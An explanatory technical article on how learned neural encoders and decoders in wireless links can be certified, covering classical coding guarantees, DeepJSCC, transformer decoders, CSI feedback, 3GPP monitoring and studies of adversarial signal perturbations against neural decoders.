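# Certifying learned encoders and decoders in communication systems

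## Learned encoders and decoders, and what it means to certify one

A learned encoder is a neural network that maps a message to the symbols a radio transmits, and a learned decoder is a neural network that maps received symbols back to a message. Most current links use encoding and decoding algorithms that engineers wrote by hand and can analyse on paper. A neural network learns its behaviour from training examples, and good results on those examples do not show how it will handle untested signals. Certification addresses this uncertainty by proof. A certificate for a decoder establishes that its error stays within a stated limit, either for every disturbance in a stated set or with a stated probability.

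### One message through a classical link

Suppose a roadside camera sends a picture of a red traffic light to a car. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz, 2018) describes the conventional chain, in which the transmitter takes three separate steps. A compression algorithm such as JPEG removes redundancy from the image and outputs a string of bits. An error-correcting code adds bits computed from that string so that the receiver can correct errors. A modulator then turns the bits into channel symbols, which are complex numbers that set the strength and phase of the radio wave. The simplest scheme, binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), sends each bit as one symbol, +1 or −1. The receiver undoes the three steps in reverse order.

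Noise at the receiver alters the transmitted symbols. The standard model of this noise is additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN). The receiver gets y = x + n, where x is the transmitted symbol and n is a random number drawn independently for each symbol from a bell curve. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, usually expressed in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB signal power is ten times noise power, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times.

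Fading strengthens or weakens the whole signal and rotates its phase. It happens because radio waves bounce off buildings and vehicles, and the copies reinforce or cancel each other at the antenna. The model becomes y = hx + n, where the complex number h multiplies every symbol. Rayleigh fading treats h as a random Gaussian number, and in slow fading h stays constant for a whole packet. A receiver normally estimates h from known pilot symbols and divides it out. The estimate is imperfect, so a small rotation remains, called the residual phase error.

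Engineers choose the compression rate and the error-correcting code together for a target channel quality. If the channel is worse than the target, the code fails, which ruins the decompressed image. If the channel is better, the image doesn't improve. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues call these two faults the "cliff effect".

### What a guarantee looks like in classical coding

The (7,4) Hamming code, which Richard Hamming introduced in 1950, turns four data bits into seven. Each of its three parity bits makes the number of ones in a group even: p1 covers d1, d2 and d4; p2 covers d1, d3 and d4; p3 covers d2, d3 and d4. The transmitter sends the bits in the order p1 p2 d1 p3 d2 d3 d4, so the data 1011 become 0110011. If noise flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 0110111. When it checks the parities, p1 and p3 fail and p2 passes. This pattern of failed checks is called the syndrome. Only d2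 is in both failing groups and not in the other, so the receiver flips d2 back.

The receiver can correct one flipped bit in any position of any message. The code has 16 valid words, called codewords, and a minimum distance of 3, meaning that any two codewords differ in at least three places. A word with one flipped bit therefore differs from the transmitted codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least two, so a receiver that picks the nearest codeword always picks the right one. This proof covers all 112 combinations of codeword and flipped bit without simulation.

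The guarantee does not cover two flipped bits. If bits four and five both flip, the receiver gets 0111111, decodes it to the nearest codeword, 1111111, and outputs 1111 instead of 1011 without detecting an error.

A similar guarantee exists for receivers that use the raw symbols and not only their signs. With BPSK, two codewords that differ in three places are a Euclidean distance of 2√3 apart. A receiver that picks the nearest codeword therefore decodes correctly whenever the noise vector is shorter than √3 (about 1.73), whether the noise is random or malicious.

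Long codes lose some of this. Yuan, Scheepers and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Design and Performance of Machine Learning Based Error Correcting Decoders* that the work of nearest-codeword decoding grows exponentially with block length. Practical receivers therefore approximate it. For low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, the usual approximation is belief propagation, an iterative algorithm that passes reliability estimates between bits and parity checks. It may not correct every error that the code's minimum distance makes correctable. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, say that classical codes have provable guarantees against random noise, but that almost nobody had studied how structured codes behave under deliberately targeted interference. Classical coding therefore sets a high standard of proof, but not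 every deployed receiver meets it.

### The learned variants

Deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), introduced by Bourtsoulatze and colleagues in 2018, replaces the transmitter's three steps with one convolutional network and the receiver's with another. The transmitter's network turns the pixels of the traffic light into complex numbers, called latent symbols, and its final layer scales them to the permitted power. The system never converts the image to bits. The largest model examined in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) turns a 32-by-32 colour image, which is 3,072 numbers, into 256 complex symbols. During training, a fixed layer between the two networks simulates the channel by applying random noise or fading, and the training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error between the image sent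 and the image decoded. DeepJSCC is attractive because image quality declines gradually as the SNR falls, without the cliff.

Other designs use a neural network only in the receiver. The Error Correction Code Transformer (ECCT) and its successor CrossMPT both decode ordinary codes this way. Park, Kwak and colleagues (2025) explain both in *Cross-Attention Message-Passing Transformers for Code-Agnostic Decoding in 6G Networks*. The network receives the syndrome and the magnitude of each symbol, which indicates how reliable the symbol is. It estimates the "multiplicative noise", the factor by which the channel multiplied each transmitted +1 or −1. A negative factor means the sign was flipped, so the receiver flips that bit back. Transformers use attention, a learned weighting of each part of the input against the others. Here the code's parity-check matrix (the table of which bits enter which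 checks) determines which pairs the network can weigh. CrossMPT updates the magnitudes from the syndrome and then the syndrome from the magnitudes, much as belief propagation does.

Yuan and colleagues work through an example with the (7,4) Hamming code, using a different bit order from the one above. The fourth symbol leaves the transmitter as −1 and arrives as +0.18. ECCT's output is −6.1 at that position and positive at the other six, so the receiver flips the fourth bit and recovers the codeword. The true factor was −0.18, so the network's output was much too large in magnitude, but the receiver uses only the sign.

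Because these decoders take only magnitudes and the syndrome as input, their performance provably does not depend on which codewords the training set contained. This result covers the exponentially many messages, but it does not bound the effect of unusual noise.

How well transformer decoders perform even on average is in dispute. Park and colleagues report the best results among single neural decoders. Yuan and colleagues compared ECCT and CrossMPT with ordered statistics decoding, a classical method that rebuilds the codeword from the most reliable received bits. The classical method did better on all three codes they tried, by about 2 dB on the longest. They also proved that an untrained network can decode optimally if its weights are the codewords. For the Hamming code, this network needs 56 connections and has the √3 guarantee by construction. So a neural network can have a guarantee,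 but this design needs one output per codeword, which means about 18 quintillion outputs for a code with 64 data bits.

Semantic communication sends only the features that a task at the receiver needs. A car, for example, may need to know only that a traffic light is red. In the system described in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026), an encoder produces the features, the channel adds noise, a decoder reconstructs an image, and a task model, here a classifier, labels it red, green or yellow. The system succeeds if the label is correct. In their survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that the received meaning can be wrong even when packet delivery and bit error rates look acceptable.

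Learned encoders and decoders can also compress the channel measurements that a link needs to operate. A base station with many antennas can aim its beam at a phone only if it has a description of the channel. In many systems, the phone must measure the channel and report back, which is called channel state information (CSI) feedback. Wen, Shih and Jin (2017), in *Deep Learning for Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, introduced CsiNet, in which a network on the phone compresses the measurements and a network at the base station reconstructs them to aim the beam. In simulated indoor channels, with the report compressed to a quarter of its size, the cosine similarity between the true and reconstructed channels was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Outdoors, with the report compressed to one sixty-fourth of its size, the similarity was 0.59. Older compression methods come with theoretical guarantees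 but often perform worse in complex deployments, according to Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Learnware for CSI Feedback*.

This last application is the closest to mobile standards. 3GPP, the partnership that writes them, studied learned CSI feedback in Release 18 and has moved it to specification work in Release 20. 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) lists the objectives, which include data collection, performance monitoring and the pairing of phone and base-station models. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LDPC codes stay in the 6G baseline for ordinary data and that 3GPP does not standardise the AI models themselves. Each vendor may train its own, in which case a proof about one vendor's decoder does not apply to another's.

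### Why training and testing fall short

DeepJSCC and CsiNet train on average squared error, and ECCT and CrossMPT train on an average of per-bit losses. A model can have a low average loss and still do terribly on individual cases. If a decoder has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.02 per pixel over 100,000 transmissions, on a scale from 0 to 1, then making one picture as bad as possible, with an error of 1, would raise the average by only about 0.00001, which would hardly affect training. The average gives only a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, at most 4% of those transmissions can have an error of 0.5 or more, and this bound applies only to the transmissions that were averaged.

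Testing on fresh data gives more useful evidence, but that evidence is still statistical. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, used a million test samples per code. For CrossMPT on a short LDPC code at 6 dB, they found a frame error rate (the share of blocks with at least one wrong bit) of about one in 50,000, or about 20 failures per million. If there had been no failures, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about three in a million. That conclusion would hold only for noise drawn the same way as in the test.

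A tester also cannot try every input. The 256 complex symbols of the large DeepJSCC model are 512 real numbers. Trying only the highest and lowest value of each would take 2^512 runs, or about 10^154, and the worst case might still lie somewhere in between. Searching for bad inputs is more efficient, and Lei and colleagues' attacks find disturbances far more harmful than random noise of equal strength. But a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful input exists, because the search may have been poor.

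### Three kinds of certificate

A worst-case certificate covers every disturbance in a precisely defined perturbation set. It guarantees that error(D(y)) ≤ τ for all y in S, where D is the decoder, S is the set of received signals those disturbances can produce, and τ is the tolerated error. In the Hamming guarantee, S contains all words with at most one flipped bit, and τ is zero. The certificate holds however the disturbance arose, even if an attacker who has studied the decoder chose it. It guarantees nothing about signals outside S, and any bounded S excludes some Gaussian noise because that noise has no maximum size.

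A high-probability certificate assumes a known noise distribution and bounds the chance of failure under it. If each bit flips independently with probability 1%, a Hamming block has at most one flip, and so decodes correctly, with probability 99.8%. But if the flips came in bursts, as they do when another transmitter interferes, the 99.8% figure would be wrong even if the overall flip rate were still 1%.

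An average guarantee over data relies on recorded transmissions, called calibration data, and assumes that future transmissions come from the same distribution. It needs no formula for the noise. For example, it might guarantee that a receiver's list of candidate messages contains the true one 90% of the time. This probability, called the coverage, is an average over everything the receiver may encounter. If ten kinds of weather were equally common, a list that always contained the true message in nine of them and never in fog would still meet the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, when the channel or the messages in use differ in distribution from those in the calibration data.

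The right kind of certificate depends on the threat. Deliberate interference requires a worst-case certificate, because an attacker's signal need not follow the noise model or resemble past data. For ordinary receiver noise, a worst-case certificate can be needlessly strict, since it gives a one-in-a-billion disturbance the same weight as a common one.

Worst-case certificates usually come from a verifier, a program that takes a network and a property of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output satisfies this condition". For the traffic light, the condition would be that the score for red stays above the scores for green and yellow. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves each property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a safe decoder, which wastes effort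 but isn't dangerous. An unsound verifier can miss a bad case, which Le and colleagues, in their DeepJSCC study, compare to an underestimated link margin that hides an outage. A bound is also called sound if it always contains the true value, however loose it is.

Many certificates also use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. It is the smallest K for which ‖D(a) − D(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖ holds for all inputs a and b. If K is 2 and a disturbance moves the received signal by 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.2. This bound is useful for decoders that output images, where a small change in pixels is harmless. A decoder that outputs bits has no finite K, because its output must jump somewhere between one codeword and the next. The relevant quantity is then the distance to the nearest jump, such as the √3 for the Hamming code.

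## What a failed encoder or decoder does to the rest of the link

Each component in a link processes the output of the one before it, so an error in one component is passed on to those after it. Later components detect some of these errors, but others reach the task model, which acts on them. Whether an error is detected depends mostly on whether the link sends anything that the receiver can check.

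### A detail lost in the encoder

Suppose a learned encoder produces the same latent symbols for a street whether its traffic light is red or green. The receiver then gets the same signal in both cases, apart from noise. If red and green are equally likely, any decoder will get the colour wrong half the time, even on a noiseless channel.

More often, the encoder preserves a little of the difference between the two images. Let d be the Euclidean distance between their latent symbols, and let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each real number. If the receiver only has to choose between these two images, the lowest error probability any decoder can achieve, however it is trained, is Q(d/(2σ)), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number exceeds z. This probability is 2.3% for d = 4σ, 31% for d = σ and 48% for d = 0.1σ.

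Training on average error encourages such losses, because important details can be small. If the lit lamp covers four pixels of a 32-by-32 image, a change from pure red to pure green affects only 8 of the 3,072 colour values. An encoder limited to a few symbols may reduce the average error more by describing the road and sky precisely than by describing the lamp. Attackers can also cause such losses. In their survey of secure semantic communication, Zhang and colleagues describe inputs that mislead the encoder while the rest of the transmitter works normally, and poisoned training data that gradually shifts the mapping from images to symbols.

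A certificate that only compares the decoder's output with and without a disturbance would not show that detail is missing, since the detail is missing from both outputs.

### A convincing wrong image

The decoder with the lowest average squared error outputs the average of all the images that could have produced the received signal, weighted by their probabilities. If a lamp in the image is equally likely to be red or green, it comes out dark yellow, halfway between the two. A classifier may then wrongly label it yellow. A generative decoder, whose training favours realistic images, could instead show a crisp red or green lamp. The image would look better, but the colour would be wrong half the time and the error would be harder to notice.

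Ordinary quality measures can miss the error too. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures image quality in dB, with higher values being better. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error. An image that is correct except for showing a red lamp as green has a PSNR of 25.8 dB and a mean absolute error of 0.0026, well within an error limit of 0.02. Because a limit on pixel error doesn't guarantee the right label, some researchers verify the encoder, decoder and task model together.

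The task model usually gives no warning when the encoder or decoder fails. *ROME* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical receiver, in which a classifier computes a probability for each label and the receiver picks the most probable one. The receiver therefore produces a label for any input, including pure noise. A car that relies on the label will not brake if the label is green.

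### A badly aimed beam

In learned channel feedback, the wrong output goes to the base station. The base station aims its beam with a precoder, a list of complex weights with one weight per antenna. In the scheme that 3GPP is standardising, the phone works out the right precoder w and compresses it, and the base station reconstructs an approximation w̃. Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, give the usual measure of accuracy, the squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS):

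SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

Here w̃ᴴw is the sum of each weight in w times the complex conjugate of the matching weight in w̃. For a phone with one antenna, the SGCS is the share of the ideal received power that still arrives. A value of 1 means perfect aim, and 0.5 means half the power is lost, or 3 dB. If every report were equally inaccurate, CsiNet's cosine similarity of 0.59 in its hardest outdoor test would correspond to an SGCS of about 0.35 and a loss of 4.6 dB.

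The power that misses one phone can interfere with others, so the damage grows with the load on the network. In February 2026, Ericsson submitted simulations of this effect to 3GPP. They compared two ways to use the same number of bits for reports on three parallel data streams. For two of the streams, one setting used 96 numbers of 2 bits each and the other used 192 numbers of 1 bit each. The 1-bit setting reached 91% of the other's throughput when the network used 20% of its radio resources, but only 69% when it used 70%. The simulations compared compression settings, not failures, but a failed decoder would also give the base station inaccurate precoders.

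A bad report affects every transmission until the next report arrives. The usual interval between reports is 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to Huang and colleagues. The data sent over the beam still has its own error-correcting code and checksum, so a failure in channel feedback mainly slows the link and seldom causes false data to be delivered.

### Numerical mismatch between sender and receiver

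Some learned systems compress an image or video into bits and send them over an ordinary digital link. An entropy coder keeps the bit string short by using fewer bits for likely values than for unlikely ones. The sender and receiver each run a copy of the same network to predict how likely each value is. The receiver can decode the bits correctly only if both copies compute the same probabilities.

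Arithmetic coding, a common form of entropy coding, represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the message contains only the letters A and B, and the sender's network gives A a probability of 0.60. A number below 0.60 means that the first letter is A, and any other number means that it is B. The decoder stretches the part it has chosen back to the full range from 0 to 1 and repeats the step for the next letter. The number 0.595 encodes a message that begins ABB. If the receiver's network computes 0.59 instead of 0.60, the receiver decodes the same number as BAA. All three letters are wrong, although the number arrived intact. In real codecs, the networks also predict each value partly from earlier ones, so one mistake distorts the later probabilities.

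Such differences arise because computers round after each step, so the result depends on the order of additions, which varies between processors. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the computer adds the two small numbers first.

*Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models* (Ballé, 2019) warned that even a slight difference between the encoder's and decoder's calculations can cause entropy coding to "fail catastrophically". The remedy, according to *Nonlinear Transform Coding* (2020), was to train the networks with floating-point numbers and run them with integers, because the order of addition doesn't affect integer sums. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) says that only the modules that affect the probabilities have to agree exactly. *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations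 Quantization* (2022) cites a codec that used integers in those modules alone and needed only 0.35% more bits for the same quality.

The problem persists in newer video codecs, which use floating-point arithmetic for speed. In *Streamable Neural Video Compression*, Arunruangsirilert, Sun and Katto (2026) tested 12 NVIDIA graphics processors in encoder-decoder pairs. Compatible pairs reached a PSNR of about 26.3 dB on high-definition video, while incompatible pairs reached only about 12 to 14 dB, with roughly 20 times the squared error. Even processors of the same generation could be incompatible, because NVIDIA's software chooses different algorithms for chips of different sizes.

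Using higher-precision arithmetic for only the few frames on which all others depend made most processors within a generation compatible and slowed encoding by about 7% on average. Using high precision throughout made three generations compatible in high definition, but not in 4K, and ran three to four times slower. These test results do not guarantee compatibility with the next processor or software update.

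Integer arithmetic doesn't always solve the problem either. Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026), in *MLVC*, encoded a video on an Apple chip and decoded it on an Intel chip, and the output was completely corrupted even with an integer version of the codec. They explain that some AI chips imitate integer arithmetic with floating-point arithmetic, while others round differently or reorder operations. Their own codec, MLVC, transmits the parameters that set the spread of each probability distribution, so the receiver doesn't have to compute them. Typically, 128 values share one parameter to limit the extra data. This design guarantees that the entropy decoder stays synchronized with the encoder on any hardware. Small rounding differences still build up in the picture from frame to frame, so MLVC removes them by sending a self-contained frame at regular intervals.

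*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) instead assumes that the sender and receiver know their distributions differ only slightly. They can then agree exactly on a third distribution. If the difference can be arbitrary, recovery is impossible.

DeepJSCC avoids this failure because it has no entropy decoder. The fixed-length formats for learned channel feedback also avoid it. A report of 64 numbers at 2 bits each always takes 128 bits, so a mistake in one number cannot shift the position of the next.

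### Sudden and gradual decline

Classical links collapse suddenly because each block's small risk of being decoded wrongly adds up over a packet. In a packet of 1,000 Hamming blocks sent with BPSK at an SNR of 9.8 dB, noise flips about one bit in 1,000, and the receiver decodes at least one block wrongly in about 2% of packets. At 7.3 dB, noise flips about one bit in 100, and the share of packets with a wrong block rises to 87%, so a drop of 2.5 dB makes the link almost useless. A single wrong bit can ruin much of a compressed image because the entropy decoder loses synchronization, as in the ABB example.

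DeepJSCC has no such threshold. As noise increases, the received symbols move further from their intended values, and the output of a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant changes gradually in response. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepJSCC with classical links under attack and argue that this smoothness also protects against deliberate interference.

But gradual decline can hide a failure, because nothing marks the point at which the image stops being good enough. The receiver can't calculate the PSNR without the original image. The classifier's label can also change abruptly while the image changes slowly. If the scores for red and green are 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order. In the Hamming example, the heavy losses at 7.3 dB would trigger the transmitter to slow down or raise its power. A DeepJSCC link would keep delivering images, perhaps with some lamps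 in the wrong colour, and there would be no obvious signal at either end to trigger a change.

### Parity checks and checksums

A link with a learned bit decoder can use the same checks as a classical link. The receiver can recompute the parity checks on the decoded block, and if any fails, the block is wrong. If they all pass, the block is a valid codeword but may not be the one that was sent. In the earlier Hamming example with two flipped bits, the receiver output 1111111, which passes every parity check but is wrong.

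For this reason, links add a checksum. The sender treats the message bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the results. For large data blocks, 5G uses a 24-bit remainder. If the errors are effectively random, each bit matches with probability one half, so the checksum misses a wrong block with probability 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 16.8 million. Real decoder errors have some structure, so this is an estimate and not a strict bound.

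At 1,000 blocks per second and CrossMPT's error rate of one block in 50,000, a receiver with a 24-bit checksum would accept a wrong block about once in 27 years. If jamming made every block wrong, it would accept one about every 4.7 hours.

When the checksum detects a wrong block, the receiver requests it again. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, a block needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, which is about 1.1 for q = 10% and 10 for q = 90%. The attempts may not be independent, though, because a learned decoder that fails on a new type of interference may fail on every retransmission until the interference stops.

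A checksum does not prove who sent a message. The calculation is public and uses no secret, so an attacker can write a false message and attach the correct checksum. An attacker can also alter a genuine message without knowing its content. Flipping a given set of message bits always flips the same checksum bits, so the attacker can work out which ones to change. Authenticating the sender requires a code that depends on a secret key. An attacker who has to guess a 32-bit code without the key succeeds with probability 2⁻³².

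Checksums on transmitted bits miss several of the failures described above. In the video tests, the decoders failed on intact files, so the checksum would have passed. A second checksum, which the sender computes on the values before entropy coding, would catch those failures. Neither checksum would show that the encoder had left out a detail.

DeepJSCC sends no bits that the receiver could check for errors. A separately sent checksum of the original image would fail every time, because the decoded image always differs slightly from the original. The sender could transmit the colour of a traffic light in the image as two well-protected bits, but a receiver that needs only the colour would then have little need for the image.

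### Detectors, ensembles and fallback

A receiver that has no bits to check can look for signs of trouble in the signal itself. ROME, the system from Zhou and colleagues, does this for image classification under jamming. Training a classifier on jammed signals makes it more resistant to jamming but often less accurate on clean signals, so ROME keeps several classifiers with different degrees of resistance. A detector, also a neural network, estimates whether jamming is present and how strong it is. ROME then combines the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to the resistant ones when the jamming is strong. Zhou and colleagues report that it adapted well to jamming of varying power in simulations. Their attacker knows the classifier and the channel statistics but not the signal being sent. Jamming designed to fool the detector as well could be harder to handle.

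False alarms limit what a receiver can do with a detector. Suppose jamming affects one block in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of jammed blocks but also flags 1% of clean ones. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real. A receiver could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but it would respond later and could miss short bursts of jamming.

Disagreement within an ensemble (a group of models that process the same signal) can also be a sign of failure, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three independent models that each fail on 1% of signals would all fail on one signal in a million. But models trained on the same data and simulated channel are not independent, and the same unfamiliar interference may cause them all to fail.

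Falling back to a classical mode can give a firmer guarantee, especially for networks such as CrossMPT that decode ordinary codes. The transmitted signal doesn't depend on which decoder the receiver uses, so the receiver can store the received symbols and run belief propagation on them whenever the learned decoder's output fails the checksum. It loses a block only if both decoders fail, and it accepts a wrong block only if the checksum misses an error. If the receiver has time to run both decoders, the learned decoder can make the link less reliable than the classical one only by producing wrong blocks that pass the checksum. This holds however badly the learned decoder behaves, so it doesn't require any proof about the network.

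DeepJSCC has no equally simple fallback. Both the transmitter and the receiver have to switch to classical compression and coding, so the receiver must first detect the problem and report it to the transmitter. Images sent before the switch may be wrong. If a low SNR caused the problem, the classical mode may fail too, unless it uses a much lower data rate.

### 3GPP monitoring of learned channel feedback

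For channel feedback, 3GPP's standards assign responsibility for monitoring and fallback. Release 19 covers CSI prediction, in which a model on the phone forecasts the channel. CSI prediction follows principles similar to those for learned beam selection in *38.300 v19.3.0*. When the model is on the phone, the base station starts the monitoring and decides how to respond to the results. It can configure the phone to send either measurements or metrics that the phone has calculated.

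According to Huang and colleagues, monitoring schemes for CSI compression are still under discussion in Release 20, and work on the release is due to continue through 2027. 3GPP's *Session Notes of AI 9.1* (2026), from the February meeting, record agreements on report sizes, data formats and the pairing of models, but none on monitoring.

Monitoring compression is harder because computing the SGCS requires both the right precoder, which only the phone has, and the reconstructed one, which only the base station has. The phone could send an accurate copy of the right precoder, but the copy would be much larger than the compressed report. For 32 antenna ports and 13 frequency bands, with 4 bits each for the real and imaginary parts, it takes 3,328 bits per stream, while the compressed report may take 128. Alternatively, the phone could run a stand-in for the base station's decoder, one of the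 options that companies have raised in 3GPP. But a stand-in may work well when the real decoder does not, particularly if the two come from different vendors.

A low SGCS also doesn't identify the cause. *Rethinking AI/ML for Air Interface in Wireless Networks* (2025) argues that monitoring should establish whether the encoder, the decoder or a change in the radio environment is responsible. The cause determines whether to retrain one part, switch to a smaller model or turn the learned function off.

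A high SGCS can also mislead. Huang and colleagues simulated a move between two standard types of urban environment, with a separate compression model for each. Switching to the right model improved the SGCS by about 10%. But the SGCS could still rise after the move if the old, mismatched model stayed in use, because the new environment's channels were simpler and easier to compress. A monitor that checks only for a drop in the score would miss the mismatch, so Huang and colleagues recommend also monitoring for changes in the environment.

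*Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) notes that 3GPP has steadily added procedures for monitoring, switching and fallback, but has been much less explicit about how quickly a correction must take effect. If reports arrive every 40 to 160 milliseconds and a monitor averages ten of them, the base station may aim its beam using bad reports for 0.4 to 1.6 seconds before fallback begins.

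## How easily learned decoders are disturbed, compared with classical ones

Studies of deliberate interference have had mixed results on whether learned decoders are easier to disturb than classical ones. Neural decoders for short coded messages usually did worse than classical decoders, but DeepJSCC withstood more interference than a classical link. In all of these studies, researchers searched for harmful disturbances and measured the damage, so the results depend on how good each search was and whether the researchers searched equally hard against the learned and classical systems.

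### Autoencoders for short messages

*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) began this comparison. It used an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together, that sent four bits in seven complex symbols. Without interference, the autoencoder had about the same block error rate as BPSK with the (7,4) Hamming code and nearest-codeword decoding. The attacker added the same waveform to every message, at a quarter of the signal's power (−6 dB), without knowing the target's weights or exact timing.

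The waveform caused more errors in the autoencoder than Gaussian jamming of the same power. The Hamming link had about the same error rate under both, and outperformed the autoencoder under Gaussian jamming too. Sadeghi and Larsson concluded that the classical scheme was more robust.

But they had designed the waveform against another autoencoder. It was an arbitrary signal to the Hamming decoder, so it is not surprising that it did no more harm than noise. With symbols of ±1, the Hamming decoder is guaranteed to correct any disturbance shorter than √3, or 1.73. A disturbance with a quarter of the signal's energy has length 1.33, so even a well-aimed attack of this power could not cause an error on a noiseless channel. On a noisy one, an attacker who knew the transmitted codeword could push the signal straight towards a neighbouring codeword and leave a margin of only 0.41. At an SNR of 8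 dB per data bit, noise would cross that margin in about 14% of blocks. Without the attack, about one block in 85,000 would fail.

*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (Dong, Wang and Yao, 2021) repeated the comparison with a weaker classical receiver that used only the signs of the symbols. The ordinary autoencoder did better than this receiver without an attack but worse with one. An autoencoder trained together with a second network that generated disturbances did better than the classical link in both cases. Training can therefore reverse the ranking under attack, although Dong and colleagues again designed all their attacks against neural decoders.

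In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders that sent three, four or six bits at a time. When the attacker knew the decoder and used 63% of the signal's power, about 20% of four-bit blocks failed at moderate SNRs, compared with 0.9% under Gaussian jamming of equal power. When the attacker used a quarter of the signal's power, the three-bit system failed in about one block in 1,000, compared with one in 100,000 under jamming.

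These attacks also worked on decoders they were not designed for. A disturbance designed for one network raised the block error rate of three related networks from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8%. The rate for a convolutional network, which has a different structure, rose from 2.4% to 8.7%. In further simulations, attacks designed without access to the target still worked under Rayleigh fading, timing errors and imperfect channel estimates, though less well when the signal path was very weak.

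Ho and colleagues also showed how easy it is to overestimate an attack's strength. Their search scored each disturbance on a few random noise samples and kept the best. The disturbances it kept appeared to cause errors in 68% of blocks, but on fresh noise they caused errors in 24%. The study included no classical code, so it shows that autoencoders are more sensitive to targeted interference than to noise, but not how they compare with classical decoders.

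### Neural decoders for LDPC and polar codes

ECCT and CrossMPT decode ordinary codes, so researchers can compare them with belief propagation on the same transmitted signal. Lei and colleagues did this at SNRs of 4 to 6 dB per data bit, using two LDPC codes, of 49 and 121 bits, and two polar codes, of 64 and 128 bits. Polar codes are another classical family, which 5G uses for control messages. Their strongest attack tailored a disturbance to each received frame. They assumed the attacker knew the decoder's weights, the transmitted codeword and the noise at the receiver. Treating the disturbance and the received signal as vectors, they limited the disturbance's length to 0.001 times the signal's.

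For CrossMPT on the 49-bit LDPC code at 6 dB, this attack raised the frame error rate from one in 50,000 to one in 26. Even at 4 dB, the decoder's error rate without an attack was lower, at one in 89. An attack that uses the same disturbance for every frame is more realistic, because the attacker doesn't need to know the message or the noise. One such attack raised the error rate to one in 640.

Lei and colleagues also applied disturbances designed for ECCT to other decoders. The table gives the average number of frames per failure for the 121-bit LDPC code at 6 dB. DDECC is a neural decoder that removes noise in repeated steps. Sum-product is the full version of belief propagation, and min-sum is a simpler approximation. Both ran for at most ten iterations.

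| Decoder | No disturbance | Random noise | Same disturbance for all frames | Tailored to each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC | 14,000 | 3,200 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The attacks on ECCT also worked against the other neural decoders but did little harm to belief propagation. Results were similar for the 128-bit polar code, where the tailored attack raised CrossMPT's failure rate from one frame in 10,000 to one in 49, and that of sum-product belief propagation from one in 680 to one in 560.

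Lei and colleagues interpret this to mean that neural decoding reduces robustness. Their evidence about the neural decoders is direct, but they never searched for disturbances that harm belief propagation. As in the 2019 comparison, they tested the classical decoders only against attacks designed for a different decoder.

### A problem with the stated size of the disturbance

In the table's random-noise column, a small amount of noise made CrossMPT fail more than four times as often, but worsened sum-product's result by about 7%. This is odd because random noise isn't aimed at any decoder, so a little of it should do little harm to any of them. On the 49-bit code, CrossMPT went from one failure per 50,000 frames to one per 9,800, or from about 20 failures in the million test frames to about 100. That difference is too large to be chance.

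On the 49-bit code at 6 dB, the received vector has a length of about 7.8, and the noise in it has a length of about 3.5. A limit of 0.001 times the received length allows a disturbance of length 0.0078, about 1/450 the length of the noise. Lei and colleagues also describe the limit as a thousandth of the signal energy. Since energy is the square of length, that would allow a disturbance of length about 0.25.

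Even the larger of these two values raises the noise power by only 0.02 dB. Between 5 and 6 dB, CrossMPT's number of frames per failure grows 33-fold, so 0.02 dB of extra noise should reduce it by about 8%. The fivefold drop corresponds to nearly 0.5 dB, which would take about 23 times as much added energy. On the 121-bit code, CrossMPT and sum-product improve at almost the same rate as the SNR rises, so equal amounts of noise should have harmed them about equally.

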